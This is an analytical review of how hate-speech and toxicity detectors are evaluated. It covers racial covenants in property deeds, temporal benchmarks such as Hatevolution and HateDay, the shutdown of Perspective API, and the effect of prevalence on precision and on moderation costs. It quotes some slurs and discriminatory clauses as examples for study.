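These percentages are not error rates, partly because the sentence scores ignore nouns, and most slurs are nouns. One sentence from the early twentieth century calls Bhutanese women the "ugliest specimens of femininity", yet its score is 0.45, well on the positive side. A sentence about a man's "gayety and carelessness" has a score of −0.71. About half of the sentences in the books also have a clearly positive score, so the sentiment scores would have contradicted RoBERTa at least half the time even if it had flagged sentences at random.

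The individual examples are more convincing. Both the RoBERTa–Perspective combination and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged "They carry faggots", from the 1850s, where the word means bundles of sticks, and "Black should never be worn at a wedding". RoBERTa and OpenAI's tool disagreed about 85% of the time. A current language model would probably classify the wedding sentence correctly, but no one has published results for one on these books.

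### Racial covenants in property deeds

In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) report much better results on old documents. They searched property deeds for racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. One from 1940 reads, "No persons not of the Caucasian Race shall be allowed to occupy", followed by an exception for servants.

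The US Supreme Court made racial covenants unenforceable in 1948, and a federal law banned them in 1968, but they remain in property records. Since 2021, California has required every county to find and redact them while keeping an unredacted copy. Santa Clara County has 24 million property records. The team worked with the county to search 5.2 million pages, mostly from before 1980.

People labelled 3,801 pages from Santa Clara and counties in other states. The team trained Mistral 7B, a small open language model, on about 80% of them and held out 739 to test it and several alternatives.

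| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.913 | 0.971 | 0.941 |
| Keyword search that allows for misspellings | 0.992 | 0.898 | 0.943 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples in the prompt | 0.993 | 0.771 | 0.868 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples in the prompt | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.943 |
| Mistral, trained on the labelled pages | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

About 70% of the test pages contain a covenant, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 in the full collection, so the test makes the keyword search look more practical than it is. The search wrongly flagged 28.9% of the test pages that had no covenant. At that rate, it would produce about 1.5 million false alarms in the full collection, where the team eventually found about 7,500 deeds with covenants. The actual number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the test set includes pages chosen because earlier models had wrongly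 flagged them.

Perfect precision on the test pages doesn't guarantee good precision in practice, since fewer than a third of the 739 pages could produce a false alarm. The team therefore also checked a random sample of 200 covenants that the model had found in the full collection. Two were wrong, a precision of 99%. County lawyers have since confirmed more than 4,500 of the results.

The evidence for recall is weaker. The team chose the first 3,000 pages for labelling by searching for words such as "Mongolian" and "Asiatic", then added pages on which earlier versions of the model had made predictions. The test set therefore contains few covenants that both methods would miss. Before the project, county staff had read 89,000 pages without such software and found about 400 covenants. Running the model on those pages would test recall more fairly.

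### How far stock wording explains the success

Covenants are easier to find than most derogatory language because lawyers and developers copied the same phrases. Most of those written after 1915 reserve the property for white or "Caucasian" people. A plain keyword search had an F1 of 0.94 on the test pages, far higher than a word list can score on Slur-Corpus.

Some detectors still made errors despite the covenants' standard wording. GPT-3.5 missed 23% of the covenants when its prompt contained no examples. Keyword searches failed on OCR errors such as "Caucian" and on "white" as a surname or part of a street name. Training on labelled pages helped Mistral handle both.

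The trained model also made mistakes when the wording stayed similar but the meaning changed. It flagged several "fair housing" clauses in deeds from the 1970s as racial covenants, although these clauses forbid owners to discriminate by race. All the Santa Clara pages in the test set were from before the 1940s, so the test could not have revealed the problem. The team fixed it by raising the confidence threshold to 75% and excluding any clause that contained the phrase "fair housing".

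Conversely, a covenant can be used to exclude people by race without mentioning race. In the 1920s, the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the use of a Detroit covenant to exclude African Americans, although its text barred only people who "would be injurious to the locality". Surani and colleagues acknowledge that their model may miss clauses like this.

Stock wording therefore explains much of the success, but the question was also unusually clear. Reviewers had to decide whether a clause restricted property by race, which usually takes no knowledge of the writer's tone or the word's history. Readers need both to judge "foxes" or "snowflake", so the deed results are a poor guide to how well a similar model would do on pamphlets or newspapers.

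### Offensive then and offensive now

A benchmark for old text needs two labels for each passage, one for whether the wording was offensive when it was written and one for whether it is offensive now. The labels can differ because wording can become offensive or stop being offensive over time.

| Use | Offensive then? | Offensive now? |
|---|---|---|
| "Faggots" for bundles of sticks, 1850s | No | No |
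| "Eskimo" in a newspaper's list of donated objects, 1890–1941 | Probably not | Yes |
| "Foxes" for Catholics, 1592 | Yes | Not to most readers |
| A clause that bars non-white residents, 1940 | Yes, to the people it excluded | Yes |

Suppose a benchmark has 100 old passages. Twenty are offensive by both standards, 30 only by today's, 10 only by those of the time, and 40 by neither. A detector that matches today's standards perfectly flags 50 passages. A historian who uses it to find language that was offensive at the time would get these results:

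Precision: 20 / 50 = 0.40

Recall: 20 / 30 = 0.67

If the benchmark had only the present-day label, the same detector would have a perfect score.

Labelling how a term came across in the past is harder because nobody can ask the original readers. Historians can use dated dictionaries, other texts by the same writer and replies from the people under attack. They also need to specify whose reaction they are judging. Reformation pamphlets addressed both the writer's own side and its opponents, and a Protestant reader would not have objected to "papists" the way a Catholic would.

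Even with such instructions, experts will sometimes disagree or lack the evidence to decide. Hoeken and colleagues gave annotators a "cannot decide" option, which their first historian used at least once in 88 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. A benchmark should keep those answers instead of forcing annotators to choose yes or no.

The Dutch newspaper corpus has only the present-day label, and the Reformation pamphlets have only the historical one. If historians added the historical label to the Dutch passages, researchers could measure how often the two labels differ and test detectors against each.

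## Hatevolution: whether fixed test sets predict performance on changing language

"Gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult in Britain in the late 2010s, so a benchmark finished before then couldn't test whether a detector recognised the insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examines whether scores on fixed benchmarks still predict how well language models detect hate speech as language changes. It concludes that they don't, but its published figures don't support that conclusion.

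### Six years of Reddit posts

The team tested 20 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Perspective API and four versions of RoBERTa trained on texts that people wrote to fool a classifier. All are now old, and GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023.

One experiment used about 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The team calculated macro F1 for each year and then averaged the yearly results:

time-sensitive F1 = (1/T) × (F1 in year 1 + ... + F1 in year T)

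T is the number of years, which is six here. GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.71, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. For most models, F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and so miss newer ones.

The posts are not ideal for testing this. They come from a dataset that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues built from social media in Singapore and labelled for online attacks, not hate speech (*Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks*, 2023). The prompt asked for a third distinction, between "respectful" and "toxic". Where the models' training cutoffs are known, most of the posts also predate them, so the models could have learned many of the new expressions before the test.

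### How the mix of posts affects F1

The paper doesn't give the share of hateful posts in each year, but readers can work it out from the scores of FLAN-T5-small, a small Google model that never flagged a post. For the label "non-hateful", such a model has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of non-hateful posts, s. This gives:

F1 = 2s / (1 + s), so s = F1 / (2 − F1)

2017: 0.671 / 1.329 = 0.50

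2022: 0.828 / 1.172 = 0.71

These shares are approximate because the team left out answers that didn't follow the prompt. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged very few posts, gives almost the same result.

| Year | Hateful posts | GPT-4o, F1 on hateful posts | GPT-4o, F1 on non-hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
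| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts falls as their share of all posts falls. Part of this drop occurs because F1 depends on that share, even when the detector's behavior stays the same. The next table shows the results for a hypothetical detector that always flags 80% of hateful posts and 30% of non-hateful ones, using 1,000 posts with the 2017 mix and 1,000 with the 2022 mix.

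| Mix | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed | Non-hateful, flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 400 | 100 | 150 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 2022 | 232 | 58 | 213 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

F1 drops by 0.13 even though the detector and the language stay the same, because precision falls when a smaller share of the posts is hateful. GPT-4o's F1 dropped by 0.16, so the mix of posts could explain about four-fifths of its decline.

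The two F1 scores and the share of hateful posts are also enough to estimate each model's recall and false positive rate.

| Model | Recall, 2017 | Recall, 2022 | False positive rate, 2017 | False positive rate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 81% | 30% | 36% |
| mT0-large | 48% | 49% | 43% | 44% |
| Perspective API | 35% | 34% | 7% | 8% |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues illustrate the long-term decline with mT0-large, an open multilingual model. Its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38, but its error rates hardly changed.

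GPT-4o flagged a larger share of non-hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017, but the difference could be chance. The published scores for 2017 fit a sample of only 120 posts, half of them hateful. GPT-4o would have flagged 18 of the 60 non-hateful posts, compared with about 22 at the 2022 rate. The yearly average also gives these 120 posts as much weight as the much larger samples from later years.

Stable error rates don't prove that the models kept up with new insults. If only a few posts in a year contain one, a model could miss them all with little effect on its score. To find out, researchers would need to label the posts that contain new expressions and score them separately. For the yearly comparison, they could publish recall and the false positive rate, or sample the same share of hateful posts from every year.

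### Sentence pairs with new words

The other experiment tested new words directly, using 341 pairs of sentences from an existing collection. The sentences in each pair mean the same, but one contains a word or expression that emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "long covid" or "doomscrolling". Some of these are existing words with a new meaning, such as "ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles (from "internal combustion engine"). Three of the authors labelled the sentences as hateful or not, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67.

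The label-flip rate is the share of pairs for which a model gives the two sentences different labels:

label-flip rate = pairs with different labels / all pairs

Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. The rate was 16% for FLAN-T5-large, 15% for GPT-3.5, 9% for GPT-4o and 3% for Perspective.

A low rate is not always good. FLAN-T5-small never changed its label because it gave every sentence the same one. DeepSeek LLM, an early model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also had a rate of zero, but it gave usable answers to both sentences in only about 1% of pairs.

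It is also unclear how many of the changes happened because a word was new, since language models sometimes change their answer even when one familiar word replaces another. To measure this, the team would have needed a third version of each sentence, with a familiar synonym.

The experiment also has few hateful sentences. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none, and its macro F1 of 0.48 implies that about 6% are hateful. The published examples of new words are ordinary words, not slurs. The flip rates therefore show that harmless changes in wording can affect a detector, but they are weak evidence about whether it would recognise a new insult.

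### Rankings on fixed and dated tests

Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran the same models on four undated benchmarks: HateCheck, with its written test sentences; HateXplain; Dynabench, a set of texts written to fool classifiers; and the Implicit Hate Corpus. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

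Seven of the eight published correlations are negative, but every 90% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for *HateCheck* and the Reddit posts, for example, runs from −0.59 to 0.13. These figures show no clear link between fixed and dated evaluations in either direction, although *Hatevolution* concludes that the two are misaligned.

The published correlations also don't match the scores in the same paper. Recalculating the rank correlations from those scores for the 20 models gives strongly positive values.

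| Fixed benchmark | Reddit posts, published | Reddit posts, recalculated | New words, published | New words, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The recalculated correlations do not match the published ones, and the cause is unknown. The mismatch also affects comparisons between fixed benchmarks. For example, the published correlation between *HateCheck* and Dynabench is 0.39, and the recalculated one is 0.93. None of the recalculated 90% intervals includes zero.

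Models that did well on the fixed benchmarks generally did well on the dated posts too, partly because a few very weak models did badly on everything. Among the ten models that did best on the Reddit posts, the correlation with *HateCheck* is −0.13, although ten models are too few for a reliable estimate.

Two of the RoBERTa models account for most of that mismatch. The last version ranked first on *HateCheck* (macro F1 of 0.95) but ninth on the Reddit posts (0.59). Its training texts were written to fool a classifier, so they may have been more like the test sentences than like ordinary posts. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.69. *HateCheck* could be used to rule out a very poor detector, but its score alone isn't enough to choose between two good ones.

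None of these correlations measures whether a model gets worse over time. The time-sensitive score is an average, so a model that improved every year could have the same score as one that declined. The score mainly shows how well a model handles Reddit posts from Singapore. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need older and newer test sets from the same source, with the same labelling rules and mix of posts.

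### Ageing training data

Earlier research looked at the age of the training data instead of the age of the benchmark. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite *Time of Your Hate* (2020), by Florio and colleagues, among the studies that found lower performance when training and test posts came from different periods. *Time of Your Hate* compared random splits, where the training and test sets both contain posts from every period, with chronological splits, where the classifier learns from earlier posts and is tested on later ones. A chronological split is closer to how a platform would use the classifier.

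Old classifiers can do much worse on new posts. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, tested the models that Davidson and colleagues released with their 2017 tweets. Accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on newer social media posts. The models' age may not be the only reason, because Davidson and colleagues selected their tweets with a word list, and accuracy depends on how texts are chosen.

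Ali and colleagues propose updating word lists automatically. Their software looks for words that people use in similar contexts to known insults, which can reveal disguised swear words such as "ducking". Human reviewers rejected 36% of its suggestions. The method could reduce the delay before a new insult is listed, but it still needs human review.

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) is the closest 2026 counterpart to *Hatevolution*. It contains 1,000 Persian tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022. Half were chosen at random and half to cover the full range of scores from an existing classifier. Three native speakers labelled every tweet, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69. The table shows average F1 for the first and last three years.

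| Detector | 2013–2015 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without training on labelled tweets | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3, trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3, trained on tweets from all ten years | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The model trained only on recent tweets did much worse on old ones. The model trained on all ten years did too, so the early tweets must also be harder for some other reason. Training on all ten years raised F1 by about 0.09 in the early period and lowered it slightly in the later one. The difference between those effects, about 0.11, is a better estimate than the full gap of 0.27 for the loss in F1 from training on a different period.

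The mix of tweets also changes, but in the opposite direction from the Reddit posts. Bokaei and colleagues report that the proportion of hateful tweets rose from 5.9% in the earliest year to a peak of 15.6%. These figures must be each year's share of all hateful tweets, since 31% of the dataset is hateful. That would mean about 18% of tweets were hateful in the earliest year and 48% in the peak year.

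This change can't explain the whole rise in scores. If a detector always flagged 80% of hateful tweets and 10% of the others, the change would raise its F1 on hateful tweets from 0.71 to 0.84, but GPT-5's score rose from 0.60 in 2013 to 0.91 in 2022. Bokaei and colleagues found that the early tweets had a more varied vocabulary, partly because of the names in them, and this variety may have made those tweets harder to classify. The yearly scores are also noisy, and GPT-5's fell to 0.70 in 2021.

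Understanding some of the tweets requires knowledge of a particular time and place. One mocks "Hassan the key-maker", a reference to Iran's former president Hassan Rouhani, whose campaign symbol was a key. The annotators labelled it as hateful towards a politician. GPT-5 flagged it, but the two models trained on the dataset did not. Another asks "what colour rope do you prefer", which Iranian readers would understand as a reference to hanging. The model trained on all ten years missed it because no single word is hostile.

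In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose generating test posts with simulated personas instead of relying on fixed collections. They found the generated posts about as varied in language and topic as datasets compiled by people. Generated posts could replace a test set that newer models have already seen. But a language model is unlikely to generate a slur it hasn't encountered, so researchers would still have to collect recent posts from real users.

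### The end of Perspective API

Researchers who study changing language also need a stable measuring tool. Many have relied on Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service.

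| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a detector to compare with others | 83 |
| To score what language models write | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To remove toxic text from training data for language models | 29 |
| As the subject of criticism | 18 |

The true number is probably higher, since the team could not obtain 57 of the papers their search found. One author classified the papers by hand. A language model used as a check gave the same category about 80% of the time, so the category totals in the table are less certain than the overall count.

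Jigsaw's Perspective API was free and fast, and it covered 18 languages. But Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a full list of changes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring old texts. In RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts for language models, about 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM, a set of tests for such models.

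If a researcher scored a forum's comments in 2019 and again in 2023 and found that toxicity had fallen by a fifth, the cause could be more polite users or a change Jigsaw made to the model. Scoring both sets again with one version of the model would distinguish these explanations, but nobody will be able to do this after December.

Even a score from a single version is hard to interpret. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset. On a platform where 5% of texts are toxic, the same score would mean only about 11%:

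odds = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.12

probability = 0.12 / 1.12 = 0.11

*Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that the model rated German text as more toxic, but Jigsaw published too little about the annotators and their work for outsiders to trace the cause.

### One tool as teacher and examiner

Researchers used Perspective to label training texts and then to grade the models trained on those labels, which can hide errors. If Perspective wrongly labels a post that uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way as toxic, a classifier that learns this mistake will be marked correct, while one that treats the post as harmless will be marked wrong.

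Developers of language models created a similar loop when they used Perspective to filter training data. Perspective flagged too much African-American English and too many posts by LGBTQ+ people, so the filter removed a disproportionate share of both. A model trained on the remaining data may understand these groups less well. If the developers then use Perspective to test the model, the test can't show what the filter removed.

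Hartmann and colleagues based this argument on published criticism and examples, and did not measure how much the loop changed any model. They acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors, so closed services that have drawn less criticism are not necessarily better.

### Archived scores and a possible successor

To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 datasets with Perspective between May and August 2026 and published the scores for 5.9 million texts. The datasets include HateCheck, HateXplain and the texts from *Hatevolution*. Researchers can compare a new detector with Perspective on any of them.

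The archive records only how the service behaved in mid-2026, so it can't be used to reproduce a result from 2019. It contains identifiers instead of texts, which protects authors' privacy and respects the datasets' licences, so a score is of little use if the post has disappeared from its original source.

Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor. Its makers should number every version, define what it measures and publish results for each language. The tool should accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and its scores should reflect how much annotators agree. It should also be open and independent of the systems it evaluates, with regular outside audits, a role for affected communities and more than one funder.

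They find no existing classifier that has both numbered versions and a clearly defined target. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherited its vague definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model without changing its name. Users of models such as ShieldGemma write their own definition in the prompt and rarely keep a record of each version.

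A detector can become outdated even if its versions are numbered. A fixed model gives repeatable results but may miss new insults. Updating it may help it catch them, but may also make old and new scores impossible to compare. A successor's maintainers could avoid this choice by keeping old versions available and running the old and new versions on the same texts after every update.

That would require steady funding, which research grants rarely provide. Information about speakers and annotators would also create privacy risks, especially for people from small or vulnerable groups. Meta set a precedent for shared control when it transferred Dynabench to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and annotation guidelines before it closes. Otherwise nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective or investigate why it rated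 German as more toxic.

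## HateDay: a random sample of one day on Twitter

Benchmarks built from search terms or written test sentences are rich in hateful text, so their scores don't show how often a detector would be right about ordinary posts. *HateDay*, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, tests detectors on 240,000 tweets drawn at random from 21 September 2022.

The sample has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 from each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, after training until their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) reached 0.7.

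On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

### Whom the tweets attack

Prevalence depends on which groups the definition of hate speech covers. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day under Twitter's own policy, which doesn't protect political groups. *HateDay* had counted attacks on such groups as hate. Under Twitter's policy, average prevalence across the eight languages was 0.29%. In India it was 0.56%, about a third of the *HateDay* figure, while in Kenya it stayed at 0.2%. Political hatred probably made up much of the hate speech *HateDay* counted in India and little of what it counted in Kenya, although other changes in the labelling may have contributed to the differences.

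Most of the remaining hate concerned race, ethnicity or national origin, and gender was the next most common category. The targets were often local, however. One violent tweet attacked Tutsi people and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. Another threatened a Greek user in the event of a war with Turkey.

Annotators can easily miss hate when it is this rare. A batch of 2,500 tweets would contain about seven hateful ones, so Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples of hate, scams or adult content in each batch. If an annotator missed any of them, the team sent the whole batch back.

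Even so, agreement on the three labels was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. In one analysis of 423 tweets finally labeled "hateful", all three annotators had chosen that label for 103, and only one had chosen it for 169. A detector that agreed with the other two annotators that one of those 169 tweets was not hateful would be scored as wrong.

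### Precision when hate is rare

Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of harmless tweets. The table shows what it would do with 100,000 tweets at different levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Hateful tweets | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, a balanced test set | 50,000 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 1.7%, as in India | 1,700 | 1,360 | 4,915 | 22% |
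| 0.7%, the average | 700 | 560 | 4,965 | 10% |
| 0.2%, as in Kenya | 200 | 160 | 4,990 | 3% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row. To reach even 50% precision at the average prevalence, it could flag no more than about one harmless tweet in 180, instead of one in 20.

Average precision falls for the same reason. In a worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), an unchanged classifier has an average precision of 0.918 when half of the cases are positive and 0.463 when 5% are. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) calculates that the score of a random ranking also falls, from about 0.51 on a balanced set to 0.011 when 1% of cases are positive. By contrast, the probability that a detector scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one doesn't depend on prevalence, so it is better for comparing test sets with different proportions of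 hateful text.

### How much of the gap prevalence explains

The best-known result of *HateDay* is a comparison of average precision on three kinds of test, averaged over the detectors.

| Test | Average precision | Expected from a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| *HateCheck*'s written sentences | 87.2% | About 69% in English |
| Academic datasets | 40% | Varies with the share of hateful posts |
| Random tweets | 9.4% | About 0.7% |

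The detectors' score on *HateCheck* is only modestly above chance, while their score on random tweets is about 13 times the chance level. These figures therefore do not necessarily show a collapse in the detectors' ability to recognise hate.

The lower prevalence of hateful texts could account for the whole drop in average precision from 0.872 to 0.094. This rough estimate assumes that a detector's scores for hateful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width. If 69% of the texts are hateful, an average precision of 0.872 means the centres of the curves are about one standard deviation apart. With the same curves and a prevalence of 0.7%, average precision would be about 0.03, which is lower than the 0.094 the detectors actually scored.

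Under the same assumption, a detector that scored 0.094 on the random tweets would score about 0.40 on an academic dataset in which roughly 7% of the posts were hateful. Many academic datasets contain far more hate than that. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, used keywords to select 1,607 tweets for training, and 33% of them were hateful. In the random Nigerian sample that Tonneau and colleagues labelled, the share was 0.17%.

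Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, and an average over several detectors can hide a few that do much better than the rest. There is a second check that doesn't need the assumption. In most of the *HateDay* samples, the tenth of tweets with the highest scores contained 70% to 90% of the hateful ones. If the figure is 80%, that threshold wrongly flags about 9.5% of the other tweets. With *HateCheck*'s mix of sentences, the same error rates would give a precision of 95%:

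0.69 × 0.80 / (0.69 × 0.80 + 0.31 × 0.095) = 0.95

On the random tweets, precision at this threshold is under 6%.

So the comparison isn't evidence that detectors recognise hate less well in ordinary tweets than in test sentences. They may even do better, because HateCheck includes many harmless sentences written to resemble hateful ones, whereas most tweets look nothing like hate speech. The low precision still matters in practice, because a platform that automatically removed every tweet these detectors flagged would remove far more harmless tweets than hateful ones, unless it set the threshold so high that it missed most of the hate.

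### Offensive posts, quotations and unfamiliar targets

Even after allowing for prevalence, the detectors still make mistakes, for which *HateDay* identifies three main causes. Detectors give high scores to offensive tweets that attack no protected group, they misclassify quoted hate as the writer's own, and they perform poorly on targets that are common on Twitter but rare in academic datasets. For example, training data made up mostly of American abuse may include few attacks on Tutsi people.

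Offensive tweets were the largest source of false alarms. Tonneau and colleagues report that they made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score. The detectors' rankings were far from perfect, but even a perfect ranking could produce a share this high. The top 0.5% of a 30,000-tweet sample is 150 tweets, and at a prevalence of 0.29% the sample contains only about 88 hateful ones. The other 62 places, or 41%, would have to go to non-hateful tweets, probably offensive ones.

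### Differences between languages

*HateDay* found an average precision of 23.1% for European languages and 9.3% for the others, using the best detector for each language. The later, larger samples have a similar gap. The next table gives their results for Perspective API, which had the highest average precision in all eight languages.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Average precision | Annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
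|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The detector itself is probably much worse at Turkish than at the other languages. Prevalence can't explain the gap in scores, since Turkish has the second-highest share of hateful tweets but by far the lowest average precision, while Portuguese has the lowest share and the third-highest score. Vague labels are also an unlikely explanation for Turkish, because its annotators agreed with each other more than those for any other language.

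English, usually the best-served language in this field, did worse than French, Spanish and Portuguese. But the Portuguese score depends on only 32 hateful tweets and the English one on 58, so small differences in this table mean little. Within English, the best average precision was 0.28 in India, 0.10 in Kenya, 0.07 in the United States and 0.05 in Nigeria. Hateful tweets were more common in India, which accounts for some of its lead.

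### What human review would cost

A detector that ranks hateful tweets near the top can still be useful if people make the final decision. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. Reviewing the top tenth would catch most of the rest, but it would take about 12,000 moderators a day, or 37,000 if three people checked each tweet. This assumes that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and that there are about 98 million original tweets a day in the eight languages, as the team's estimates imply.

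To find a cheaper approach, the team tried to reduce how many people see hate instead of how many hateful tweets remain. They multiplied each tweet's hate score by a measure of the likes, replies and shares it received in its first ten minutes, then simulated moderators working down the resulting list.

| Goal, in all eight languages | Cost with three reviewers per tweet, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
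|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 7.9% (about $400 million a year) |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 16.6% (about $840 million a year) |

Meeting the first goal with one reviewer per tweet would cost 2.6% of revenue. Meeting it for English alone, with three reviewers per tweet, would cost about 1.3%, well below the maximum fine of 10% of turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act. The moderators Twitter reported having in 2023 would have prevented only about a quarter of the engagement, on average, in the six languages with published staffing figures. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because detection is technically impossible.

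The 7.9% is probably too optimistic in one respect, because the simulation used engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure the harm prevented. That engagement has already happened by the time a moderator sees the tweet. A moderator can prevent only later engagement, which early engagement predicts imperfectly, so the real benefit would be smaller. On the other hand, the team assumed slow and repeated reviews, which raises the estimated cost.

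The savings also come from ignoring tweets that few people see. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, so their combined score is zero and they go to the bottom of the list. These could include a threat sent as a reply to one person, who may well read it.

### GPT-5.1 on the same day's tweets

Most of the detectors in these studies are older classifiers, chosen by number of downloads in August 2024. Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a much newer language model from OpenAI. It had high recall but very low precision, so a platform that used it to remove tweets automatically would also have removed many harmless ones.

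Part of the low precision may come from the prompt. The annotators looked for tweets that directly attacked a protected group or promoted violence against it. Under the prompt, GPT-5.1 also had to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. A model that followed this instruction would flag some tweets that the annotators had good reason to label as offensive or neutral. When fewer than 3 tweets in 1,000 are hateful, even a small number of extra flags can greatly reduce precision.

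GPT-5.1 also gave only a yes or no for each tweet, so the test doesn't show how well it could have ranked tweets for human review, where the older classifiers were most useful. Stronger models have appeared since, and a fair test of them would use the annotators' definition and ask for a score for each tweet.

### Estimating recall from a random sample

In a random sample, unlike one collected with search terms, every hateful tweet posted that day had the same chance of selection, whether or not it contained a known slur. If the labels are right, the share of hateful tweets in the sample that a detector flags is therefore an unbiased estimate of its recall on all the day's hateful tweets.

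The number of hateful tweets in the sample limits how precisely recall can be estimated. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a sample of 20,000 contains about 140. If a detector flags 80% of them, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With Kenya's 40 or so hateful tweets, it is about 12 points. Estimating a recall of 80% to within 5 points requires about 246 hateful tweets, and the table shows how much labelling that would take.

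| Prevalence | Tweets to label | Labels, with three annotators per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 14,500 | 43,000 |
| 0.7% | 35,000 | 105,000 |
| 0.2% | 123,000 | 369,000 |

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that it should mean precision and recall. Their example is a filter that removes any comment containing one of ten words. On 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic, the filter had nearly 95% accuracy but only 33% recall.

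Precision is easy to estimate because annotators need to check only a sample of what the filter removed. To estimate recall, they also have to search the comments it let through, where toxic ones are rarer (4.1% in this case). If 1 in every 1,000 posts that a platform's filter let through were a violation, estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 96,000 random posts.

### Sampling by detector score

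Researchers can reduce this cost by labelling a larger share of the posts that a detector scores highly, then correcting for the imbalance with weights. In this invented example, a detector scores a million posts and flags the top 3%. Annotators label 10,000 posts from three bands of scores. Each labelled post's weight is the number of posts it represents, which is the size of its band divided by the number labelled there. In the top band, the weight is 15.

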